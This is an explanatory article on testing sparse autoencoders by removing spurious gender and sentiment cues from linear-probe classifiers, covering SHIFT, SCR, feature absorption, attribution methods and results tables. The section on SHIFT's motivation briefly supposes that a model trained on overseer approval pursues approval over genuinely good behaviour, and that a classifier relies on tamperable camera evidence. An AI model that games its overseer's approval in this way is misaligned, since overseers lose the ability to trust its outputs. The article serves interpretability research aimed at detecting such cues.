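# Testing sparse autoencoders by removing spurious correlations from a classifier

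## Spurious cues, probes and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs because single neurons in a language model rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise, and they hope that the learned directions will. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model to compare with the dictionary. One indirect test is to take a classifier that relies on the wrong cue, switch off the parts of the SAE that carry the cue, and see whether the classifier improves. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method they named SHIFT, in which a person judges what to remove. Two automated scores were later developed from SHIFT,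 Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), and both are among the eight evaluations in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Chanin (2026) audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using either score.

### A classifier with the wrong cue

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but that the classifier should not use. In the example that Marks and colleagues made standard, a classifier predicts a person's profession from a short biography, and the training data contain only male professors and female nurses. Profession is the intended label and gender is the spurious attribute. Because the two always agree in this ambiguous set, a classifier can label every training example correctly by looking only for "she" or by using the description of the person's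 work, so training accuracy does not show which cue it uses.

A balanced test set can show whether a classifier relies on gender or profession. It holds equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that uses only gender gets the profession wrong in half of the examples. Marks and colleagues chose a perfect correlation between gender and profession as the worst case. Weaker correlations occur in ordinary practice, for instance when the examples of different classes come from different sources.

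The biographies come from a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built for *Bias in Bios*, a study of gender bias in occupation classifiers. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This gave them 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. They took the occupation label from the opening sentence, then removed that sentence so that a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example of a nurse, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience with patient support and diabetes. They took the gender label from the pronouns, so it is binary, which *Bias in Bios* acknowledges is a simplification.

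Gender and occupation are correlated in the full dataset, even before any filtering. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion, and a simple classifier based only on which words occur in a biography identified the occupation of 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", which narrowed the gaps between men and women but did not close them. On the scrubbed text, with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, a neural network still predicted gender correctly 68.2% of the time, relying on words like "women", "husband" and "mother". The researchers concluded that deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible. This is a good part of the appeal of working inside a model instead, where a cue that is scattered over the text may be represented more compactly.

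### Linear probes

Marks and colleagues turned a language model into a profession classifier by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. At each layer, the model has one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). Because biographies differ in length, the usual approach is to average the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ into one, which is called mean-pooling, and then fit a logistic regression on the average.

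$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad P(\text{nurse}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot \bar{x} + b)$$

Training adjusts only the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$, and the language model stays frozen. Marks and colleagues took their vectors from the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with about 70 million parameters. Using the last token's vector instead of the average worked slightly worse.

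They trained a biased probe on the ambiguous set and tested it on the balanced set. Its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. In the worst of the four groups, it got only 24.4% of professions right. An oracle probe, trained on profession labels from the balanced set, reached 93.0% on profession. So the activations contained nearly all the information needed to classify profession, but the biased probe used little of it. An SAE can be judged by how much of the gap between 61.9% and 93.0% it helps close.

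### What an SAE computes

Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries. In its basic form, an SAE encodes it into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero, and decodes $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $m$ units is a latent. It has an activation $z_j$, which varies with the input, and a decoder direction $d_j$, a fixed column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that normally has length one. Training minimises

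$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation and the right-hand term, the sum of the latents' activations, keeps most of them at zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade between them. Nobody supplies labels at any stage, so whether a latent matches "female" or "nurse" or nothing nameable is left to the training.

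An SAE's width is its total number of latents, $m$, and its L0 is the average number active on an input. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. On the model's main layer outputs, between 54 and 108 of these latents were active at a time, depending on the layer. Across all the places in the model where they trained SAEs, the error was between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. If some of the information about gender is in that error, switching off latents can't remove it, whichever latents are chosen.

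An SAE describes a vector using more directions than the vector has dimensions. The reason is a hypothesis that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) set out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*: a model represents concepts as directions and has many more of them than dimensions, which works because only a few are active on any one input. Here, "feature" means such a direction in the model itself, and "latent" means the SAE's estimate of one.

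Later designs mostly change how latents are set to zero. The ReLU SAE above relies on the penalty, which also shrinks every activation towards zero. A TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 in advance and needs no penalty. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the same quota across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent below a learned threshold, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on L0 itself instead of on the sum of activations. The exception here is the Matryoshka SAE of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which nests several dictionaries inside one another and requires the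 smallest, made up of the earliest latents, to reconstruct the input on its own.

### Splitting and absorption

Two faults of SAEs matter for any test that works by removing latents.

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE becomes two or more narrower latents in a larger SAE. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looks for it by training probes, each limited to a fixed number of latents, to recognise a token's first letter. For the letter L, a probe with two latents did markedly better than a probe with one, which suggests that the SAE had divided "starts with L" between them. For N, the second latent added almost nothing. Splitting is not necessarily a mistake, since capital L and lowercase l are different characters. But if an SAE has split gender across forty narrow latents, removing five of them will leave most of the gender information in place.

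Feature absorption is worse, because it makes the latent's label misleading. It arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Ideally, the SAE would have a latent for each concept, and both would fire on a text about pigs. But the SAE can use fewer active latents by folding the mammal direction into the pig latent and letting the mammal latent fire on every mammal except pigs. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues describe a typical case, in which a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" fires on 95% of such tokens but not on an arbitrary 5%, where a more specific latent fires instead.

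Training pushes this way because merging the two latents lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the pig and mammal directions are perpendicular, each of length one, and an input contains one unit of both. Two separate latents reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent that points halfway between them also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation and penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The merger also reduces L0 from two to one, and no term in the loss penalizes it.

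An SAE can make the same saving with concepts that merely tend to occur together. If it has latents to spare, it could use one for "female nurse", and removing that latent to get rid of gender would also remove some information about profession.

*A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. The Matryoshka design partly addresses this by making the early latents capture general features without relying on later ones to fill gaps. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not ensure that the same useful latents reappear from one training run to the next.

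### Why sparsity and reconstruction are not enough

Researchers cannot grade an SAE by comparing its latents with the model's true features because, as Makelov and colleagues note, those features are unknown, and SAEs are trained to find them. So for some time researchers compared SAEs by the two quantities in the training loss, sparsity and reconstruction. They plotted L0 against either the squared error or the "loss recovered", which measures how well the language model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. On this scale, 1 is the untouched model and 0 is the model with that activation set to zero. A new design counted as progress if it reconstructed better at the same L0.

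Accurate reconstruction and sparsity are each easy to achieve alone. Principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along its directions of greatest variance, reconstructs activations perfectly but has nearly every component active on every input. Requiring both properties rules out that solution, but not every unhelpful one. In the limiting case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of infinite width could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 by keeping a separate latent for each possible activation. This SAE would be a lookup table, with "female" and "nurse" combined in one entry and "female" and "professor" in another, and it would top the old rankings without explaining anything.

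Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, but the merged pig latent is a small step towards it, and the step looks like an improvement on the usual plot. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs can drop a concept. They trained SAEs on the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, during a task that involved identifying which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. When two attributes both mattered to the task, the SAEs tended to pick up only the one with the larger magnitude, even when the difference was slight.

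These problems matter more because researchers are mostly comparing similar SAEs, not choosing between very good and very bad ones. Chanin observes that designs advance through small comparisons, such as a different penalty or activation function, and that later work builds on whichever variant won. If the measure ranks the variants wrongly, the errors accumulate.

### The case for removing a concept

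In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an SAE by what one can do with it. If a concept is represented by a few latents that represent only that concept, then setting them to zero (zero-ablation) should remove the concept and little else. A classifier for the concept should then perform much worse, while classifiers for other concepts should hardly change.

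The biased probe is linear, so each latent adds its own amount to the probe's output, and zeroing a latent removes that amount. If the SAE represents gender in a few latents separate from profession, zeroing them leaves the probe with only its weaker reliance on profession, and its accuracy on profession should rise from 61.9% towards the oracle's 93.0%. If the SAE spreads gender over many latents, accuracy will stop rising early because most of the gender cue remains. If it mixes gender with profession, the ablation will also damage the profession signal the probe needs. *SAEBench* calls the two requirements completeness (a small set of latents captures the whole concept) and isolation (different concepts use different latents).

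The test sets latents to zero rather than increasing them or making them negative. Steering a model in those ways is a common method of changing its behaviour, but it is too lenient a test here. Karvonen and colleagues argue in *SAEBench* that a hard enough push on a few latents can change the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Zeroing removes a concept completely only if one has found all the latents that carry it.

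The argument assumes that the language model itself represents gender and profession separately. People chose those two concepts, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that human-chosen concepts may not match the model's representations. If Pythia-70M had a single direction for something like "female nurse", an SAE that accurately reproduced that direction would fail the test.

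## SHIFT, where a person removes the features that should not matter

Retraining the profession classifier on a balanced set of biographies could repair it, but Marks and colleagues wanted a method for people who have no such set. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), relies on a person's judgement about latents. Nearly all earlier ways of removing a spurious correlation, such as giving rarer groups more weight in training or erasing a concept from the activations, depend on disambiguating data, meaning labelled examples in which the cue and the intended label do not match.

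### Why the labels may not exist

SHIFT is motivated by a problem in AI safety. Developers train language models partly by rewarding outputs that a human overseer approves of. On easy tasks, the overseer approves of exactly the good outputs, so approval and desirable behavior predict the reward equally well, and it is impossible to tell from the training data which one a model has learned to pursue. The two may differ on tasks too hard for the overseer to check, but labels that distinguish them would have to come from those same tasks, where the overseer's labels are least reliable.

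Marks and colleagues also object on principle. They argue that an unintended cue is a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts the label. A method that finds bad cues by looking for cases where they fail will miss a cue that never fails in the available data.

Samuel Marks, the paper's first author, formalized this problem in a 2024 post, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ give the same answer, $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$, on every input from an ambiguous distribution, but only one does so in the intended way. The task is to predict which will be more accurate on a wider distribution, using their internal activations but no labelled examples on which they disagree. The hard version also rules out unlabelled inputs from the rest of the wider distribution. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to one simple case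 of the hard version. The experiment differs slightly from the problem because it has only one classifier to assess, though he expects that to make the task harder.

### Finding the latents that drive the classifier

SHIFT starts with a biased classifier and SAEs trained at many places in the language model. For Pythia-70M, those places are the word embeddings, the attention and feed-forward components of each layer, and each layer's main output. About half a million latents feed the classifier, too many for a person to read, so the first step is to find the ones that most affect its output.

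Marks and colleagues measure how much a latent matters by its indirect effect. Let $m$ be a number computed from the model's output and $a$ the latent's activation. The indirect effect is the change in $m$ when one replaces $a$ with some other value and recomputes everything that depends on it:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x)$$

When researchers have pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they take $a_{\text{patch}}$ from the second input, which is called activation patching. Biographies are not paired this way, so SHIFT sets $a_{\text{patch}} = 0$. For $m$, it uses the classifier's loss, $-\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive indirect effect means the loss rises when the latent is set to zero, so the classifier was relying on that latent.

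On the ambiguous set, a latent for "she" and a latent for nursing both have positive effects, because both help pick out the nurses. The ranking therefore shows which latents the classifier uses, but not which ones it should use.

Computing the indirect effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for each latent. This gets out of hand quickly: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation, which assumes that the loss changes along a straight line as the activation changes:

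$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient $\nabla_a m$ for every latent at once, but the gradient only describes how $m$ changes near $a$. Suppose a latent has activation 3, and the loss is 2 when the latent is off, falls by one for each unit of activation up to 2, and stays flat after that. Switching the latent off raises the loss from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as zero.

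Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, a technique from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that averages the gradient over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \Big|_{\alpha a + (1-\alpha)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}$$

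They set $N = 10$. In the example above, the ten points are 0, 0.3 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is −1 at seven of them and zero at three, so the average is −0.7 and the estimate is $-0.7 \times (0 - 3) = 2.1$, close to the true value of 2.

Missing a latent is a worse error here than flagging one needlessly, because the person can dismiss a needless latent after a minute of reading but never sees a missed one, which stays in the classifier. Attribution patching is prone to misses. Kramár and colleagues found that they happen in the flat region just described and also through cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers, and a small error in estimating either effect makes the total look negligible.

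The accuracy of the approximations depends on what one measures. When Marks and colleagues compared them with exact effects on 30 sentences from a grammar task, attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the early layers, where integrated gradients did much better. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak correlation between attribution patching and exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as they should be. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component. They also estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more, so the method that suited Pythia-70M would need a lot of compute on today's larger models. Yin,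 Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead fit a sparse linear regression from the latents to the label, which needs no gradients through the language model, and get comparable accuracy with much less compute.

For each latent, Samuel Marks and colleagues summed the estimated effects over all tokens in a biography, then averaged over biographies. They kept the latents above a threshold, which Marks called arbitrary. This left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

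### Judging, removing and retraining

In the second step, a person judges whether each latent on the list is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues did this on Neuronpedia, a website that shows the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to predict. One latent in Pythia's fourth attention layer fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that fires on "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents to be irrelevant to profession. Many of the irrelevant Pythia latents detect gendered pronouns or names.

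The Gemma experiment used SAEs with 16,384 latents each from Gemma Scope, a public collection. It left out the embeddings, for which only small experimental SAEs existed. Some latents fire mainly on the marker at the start of every text. These can have large effects on the output, but the researchers could not interpret them, so did not judge or remove them.

The third step is zero-ablation. If $S$ is the set of latents to remove at some place in the model, the activation there becomes

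$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

The SAE's reconstruction error and every latent outside $S$ stay in $x'$, so an imperfect reconstruction does not harm the classifier. The latents in $S$ lie in many layers, and the model recomputes the later layers after each removal, so an early latent's effect on the classifier need not be a simple sum, as it is at the layer the probe reads.

The optional fourth step is to retrain the linear head on activations from the ablated model, leaving the language model unchanged. This step reuses the ambiguous set, the data that caused the original problem. If the ablation has removed gender from the activations, the new head can fit the labels only by using profession, which repairs the classifier. Retraining also tests the ablation, because the new head can learn to use gender again if the activations still encode it.

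### Results on both models

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Random ablation removes the same number of latents as SHIFT but picks them at random. Concept bottleneck probing, which they adapted from work on medical images, uses no SAE. They chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and took the model's representation of each. They then measured each biography's similarity to each keyword and trained a linear probe on only those 20 numbers, using the ambiguous set. This method requires knowing what the classifier should use, but not what it should avoid.

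The two "skylines" have an advantage over SHIFT because they use the balanced set to choose what to remove. The feature skyline zeroes the 55 or 43 latents on the list that contribute most to accuracy on gender. The neuron skyline does the same with ordinary neurons, but sets them to their average value instead of zero.

The figures below are percentages on the balanced set. A perfect profession classifier would match gender half the time, so the ideal gender score is 50.

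| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biased classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
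| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT equals the oracle's profession accuracy on both models, without a single label from the balanced set. (The researchers did use that set once, to pick the layer for the Gemma classifier. Many layers did equally well on the ambiguous data, and they chose the one where the biased classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement.)

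Ablation contributes more of the improvement on Pythia than on Gemma. On Pythia, ablation alone accounts for 26.6 of the 31.2 points gained. On Gemma, it accounts for only 8.3 of 27.3, raising profession accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and the rest comes from retraining. The first version of the paper, which covered only Pythia, credited ablation with "the bulk of the improvement", which is not true for Gemma.

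Some arithmetic suggests what went wrong on Gemma. Let $P$ and $G$ be the accuracies on profession and gender, $s$ the average profession accuracy for the two groups that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses), and $c$ the average for female professors and male nurses. With four groups of equal size,

$$s = P + G - 0.5, \qquad c = P - G + 0.5$$

For the original Pythia classifier this gives 99.3% and 24.5%, as expected if it relies on gender. For Gemma after ablation it gives 77.5% and 74.5%, so the two kinds of group now differ little. The worst group is still at 50.0%, however, and for the averages to work out it must be either the female professors or the male nurses, with the other at about 99%. The ablated classifier therefore probably predicts one label too often, getting one profession nearly always right and the other only about half the time. The head's weights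 and offset were fitted to activations that still contained gender, and removing 43 latents shifted those activations. The activations still contained information about profession, as the 95.0% after retraining shows.

Concept bottleneck probing does better on Gemma than SHIFT without retraining, by 90.2% to 76.0% on profession and by 86.7% to 50.0% in the worst group. The comparison is a little unfair to SHIFT, because the bottleneck probe is fitted to its own inputs while the ablated classifier keeps its old head. Concept bottleneck probing is behind SHIFT with retraining by 4.8 points on Gemma and 9.8 on Pythia, but it reaches most of that accuracy with 20 keywords and no SAEs, which is much less work.

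The neuron comparison is the best evidence that the SAEs contribute something. Marks and colleagues planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret hardly any of them. One neuron, for example, seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens with capital letters or numbers. Even when the balanced set was used to choose which neurons to remove, removing them helped only modestly on Pythia and made the Gemma classifier worse than before. They attribute this to the neurons most involved in gender also being useful for profession. One reason for caution is that the comparison removes equal numbers of neurons and latents, although in the paper's grammar experiments it took far more neurons than latents to account for the same behaviour. Another is that the neuron skyline has no retrained version, while retraining made most of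 the difference for SHIFT on Gemma.

Random ablation had almost no effect, and a large effect was always unlikely. More than half of the latents in each Pythia SAE do not fire in a batch of 512 tokens, so a random sample of all the latents consists mostly of ones that are already at zero.

### Separable latents and recognisable latents

The experiment supports two claims, one more strongly than the other. The first is that the SAEs represent gender and profession with different latents, so a person can remove one and keep the other. The second is that a person can recognise which latents to remove without being told what the spurious cue is.

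The evidence for separability is stronger. After the ablation, a new head trained on data where gender perfectly predicts the label still uses profession, and its predictions match gender only 52.0% of the time on Pythia and 52.4% on Gemma. But the task may be easy, since *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well.

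Accuracy after retraining is also of little use for comparing SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports 93.4% on Pythia after retraining with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, and 93.1% with the general-purpose SAE. Both were already above the oracle's 93.0%, so a better SAE had nothing left to gain. Accuracy before retraining leaves more room for improvement, but it can be low because the head is badly fitted even when the latents are fine, as happened with Gemma.

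The people who judged the latents had built the dataset and knew that gender was the cue. The procedure does not require that knowledge, and someone without it would surely notice dozens of latents for "she" and women's names, but the experiment did not test this. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. They did ask outside raters, mostly machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, to rate how interpretable the units were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 Pythia latents with the largest effects on the biography task averaged 81.5, and the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. These ratings show that people find the latents easy to describe, which is slightly different from deciding whether a classifier should use them.

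Marks and colleagues cite the feature skyline as evidence that their judgements were close to optimal, since it has the same profession accuracy as SHIFT on Pythia and is not far ahead on Gemma. This is weaker than it sounds. Both methods choose from the same short list, and on Gemma, any two choices of 43 latents out of 46 share at least 40. On Pythia, 55 latents picked blindly from the 67 would include about 45 of the ones that the researchers removed. A better control would have been to remove a random 55 from the list, or all 67, and retrain. Without it, one cannot say how much of the success came from human judgement and how much from a list that was mostly gender already. (The skyline's worst-group figure on Pythia, 62.9%, also looks doubtful. Given the skyline's other two Pythia figures, and four equal groups, some other group would need an accuracy above 100%.)

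A commenter on *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* questioned whether SHIFT had done without disambiguating data. The researchers interpreted the latents with passages from The Pile, a large general collection of text that presumably includes male nurses and female professors. If the interpretations depend on such passages, SHIFT did use disambiguating data, though without labels. Samuel Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would have worked about as well, since they are enough to show that a latent fires on female pronouns. They could not rule out a latent that fires on "she" only when it refers to a nurse, but he considers this far-fetched. He concedes that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviours.

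He also admits that interpreting the latents was trivial in this experiment and would probably fail in the cases that motivated the work. Suppose one classifier classifies statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart humans would think them true. A person reading the latents would have to tell a latent for "true" from a latent for "true according to smart humans", and both would fire on much the same text. With SHIFT, telling the latents apart would then be as hard as telling the classifiers apart. He is more hopeful about detecting tampering with measurements. For example, if a classifier is supposed to detect whether a vault is secure but relies on what the cameras show, the latents about cameras should be easier to spot.

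For their automated score, SCR, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a probe trained to predict the spurious attribute. SCR therefore does not test whether people can recognise the right latents, and someone must specify that the cue is gender before the procedure can select latents to remove.

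## Building a classifier that has learned the wrong cue

SHIFT repaired a classifier for one pair of professions and one cue. To turn the experiment into a score for comparing SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues needed a set of biased classifiers that relied only partly on the wrong cue. They described how to build them in the 2024 paper on concept erasure and changed some of the settings for *SAEBench*.

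### Two datasets and eight pairs

The biographies from *Bias in Bios* supply profession and gender. A second dataset, McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews 2023*, supplies product category and sentiment. It covers 33 product categories, and its star ratings show whether a review is positive or negative. An SCR settings record on Hugging Face lists the reviews under a name ending in "1and5", so the benchmark presumably uses only one-star and five-star reviews.

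For each pair of classes, the construction is the same as in SHIFT. The ambiguous set might hold only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs, so that a probe can separate them by topic or by tone. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues use eight pairs:

| Dataset | Class pairs |
|---|---|
| Biographies | professor / nurse; architect / journalist; attorney / teacher; surgeon / psychologist |
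| Amazon reviews | software / electronics; books / CDs and vinyl; industrial and scientific / toys and games; pet supplies / office products |

The 2024 paper used only the first two biography pairs. It used more than one pair so that the score would depend less on any one choice of classes. The researchers picked pairs for which the biased probe reached an accuracy of at least 0.6 on both attributes (profession and gender, or product category and sentiment).

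Whether a pair meets this rule depends on the language model as well as the texts. Probes on Pythia-70M were poor at identifying product categories, so Karvonen and colleagues left out the Amazon data for that model. Anyone who runs SCR on a new model should therefore check the two accuracies first.

### Probe settings

The probe is again a linear classifier on the frozen model's activations. Training goes through the examples in batches and adjusts the probe's weights after each batch. An epoch is one pass through all the examples, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustments.

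| Setting | 2024 paper | *SAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens per text | 128 | 128 |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 5 | 20 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | none listed | 0.001 |

The L1 penalty adds 0.001 times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. Either cue is enough to fit the ambiguous set, so the penalty should favour whichever one the probe can use with less total weight. Training for four times as many epochs also raises the number of weight updates from 1,250 to 5,000, though the settings include an option for stopping early, so 5,000 may be an upper limit. The probes in *SAEBench* therefore differ somewhat from those in the 2024 paper, and the accuracies reported there may not hold for them.

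Setup, which includes training the probes, happens once for each model and layer. For Gemma-2-2B, the SCR setup takes about 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, and each SAE then takes about six minutes. All the SAEs compared on a given model and layer use the same biased probes, so differences between probes can't explain differences in their scores. However, an odd probe can still make the whole comparison uninformative.

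### What a biased probe can score

The probe's accuracy on one attribute constrains its accuracy on the other. Suppose profession is the intended label and gender is the spurious attribute. The two attributes imply the same answer in half of the balanced set (male professors and female nurses) and conflict in the other half. Let $a$ be the probe's accuracy on the first half (written $s$ in the arithmetic for SHIFT), and let $c$ be the share of conflicting cases in which the probe's answer matches the profession.

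On the agreeing half, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender, so this half adds $a/2$ to both accuracies. On the conflicting half, every answer matches exactly one of the two attributes. This half adds $c/2$ to the accuracy on profession and $(1-c)/2$ to the accuracy on gender:

$$P = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + 1 - c}{2}, \qquad P + G = a + \frac{1}{2} \le 1.5$$

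Karvonen and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that a biased probe can have a mean accuracy, $(P + G)/2$, of at most 75% on the balanced data. The same limit holds for any classifier that gives one answer per text, biased or not, because in the conflicting half a gain on one attribute is always an equal loss on the other. Either accuracy alone can exceed 75%. For example, a probe that always follows profession has $P = 1$ and $G = 0.5$.

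Solving for $a$ and $c$ gives the same formulas used for SHIFT, $a = P + G - 0.5$ and $c = P - G + 0.5$. The 2024 paper reports $P$ and $G$ for the two biography pairs on both models, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Model and pair | Profession, $P$ | Gender, $G$ | $a$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor / nurse | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-70M, architect / journalist | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
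| Gemma-2-2B, professor / nurse | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect / journalist | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All four probes are within about a point of the ceiling. They make almost no mistakes when the cues agree, so they differ in $c$, which describes how they classify examples where the cues conflict. Since $a$ is close to 1, requiring both accuracies to reach 0.6 amounts to requiring $c$ to be between 0.2 and 0.8.

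### Why the probe should use both cues

Unlike the last step of SHIFT, SCR does not retrain the probe after the ablation, so removing latents can take a cue away from the probe but cannot teach it a new one. If the biased probe gives no weight to profession, it has no cue left once gender is removed. Removing gender also helps little if the probe already decides almost every conflict by profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore wanted probes that had learned some of each, and they warn that when a probe scores 50% on one attribute and 95% on the other, removing the stronger one cannot help much with the weaker.

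The warning is slightly overstated, because low accuracy on profession does not prove that the probe gives it no weight. Suppose that in every text gender adds 2 or −2 to the probe's output, profession adds 1 or −1, and the sign of the total determines the answer. Gender then determines the answer whenever the two cues disagree, so accuracy on profession is 50%. But removing gender completely leaves only the 1 or −1 from profession, which gives the right profession every time. In real biographies the contributions vary from text to text, so the weaker cue sometimes outweighs the stronger one, and $c$ is a rough measure of the weaker cue's strength.

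The researchers' rule is a reasonable safeguard, but it can exclude probes that would have worked. In the 2024 paper, they trained a biased probe for professors and nurses on Pythia-70M to compare their SAEs with the ones in SHIFT. The probe was only 59% accurate on profession, so it would have narrowly failed the rule. Removing gender latents from a single TopK SAE raised its accuracy to 90%.

### Small changes in training give a different probe

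Either cue, or any mixture of the two, fits the labels in the ambiguous set, so the details of training partly determine which one the probe uses.

Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-2B with a large batch size and got less than 55% accuracy on gender. By the formula above, if $a$ is close to 1, such a probe classifies more than 90% of conflicts by profession. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture of the two cues, which left more room for ablation to improve the probe and made the differences between SAEs clearer. A high learning rate made both the strength and the direction of the bias vary.

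They do not explain the effect of batch size. One possibility is that larger batches mean less training when the number of epochs is fixed. With 4,000 examples and five epochs, a batch size of 16 gives 1,250 adjustments, and a batch size of 256 would give about 80. Once the probe fits the labels with one cue, its errors are small and push it only weakly towards the other, so a short run may end with a probe that uses mostly the cue it learned first.

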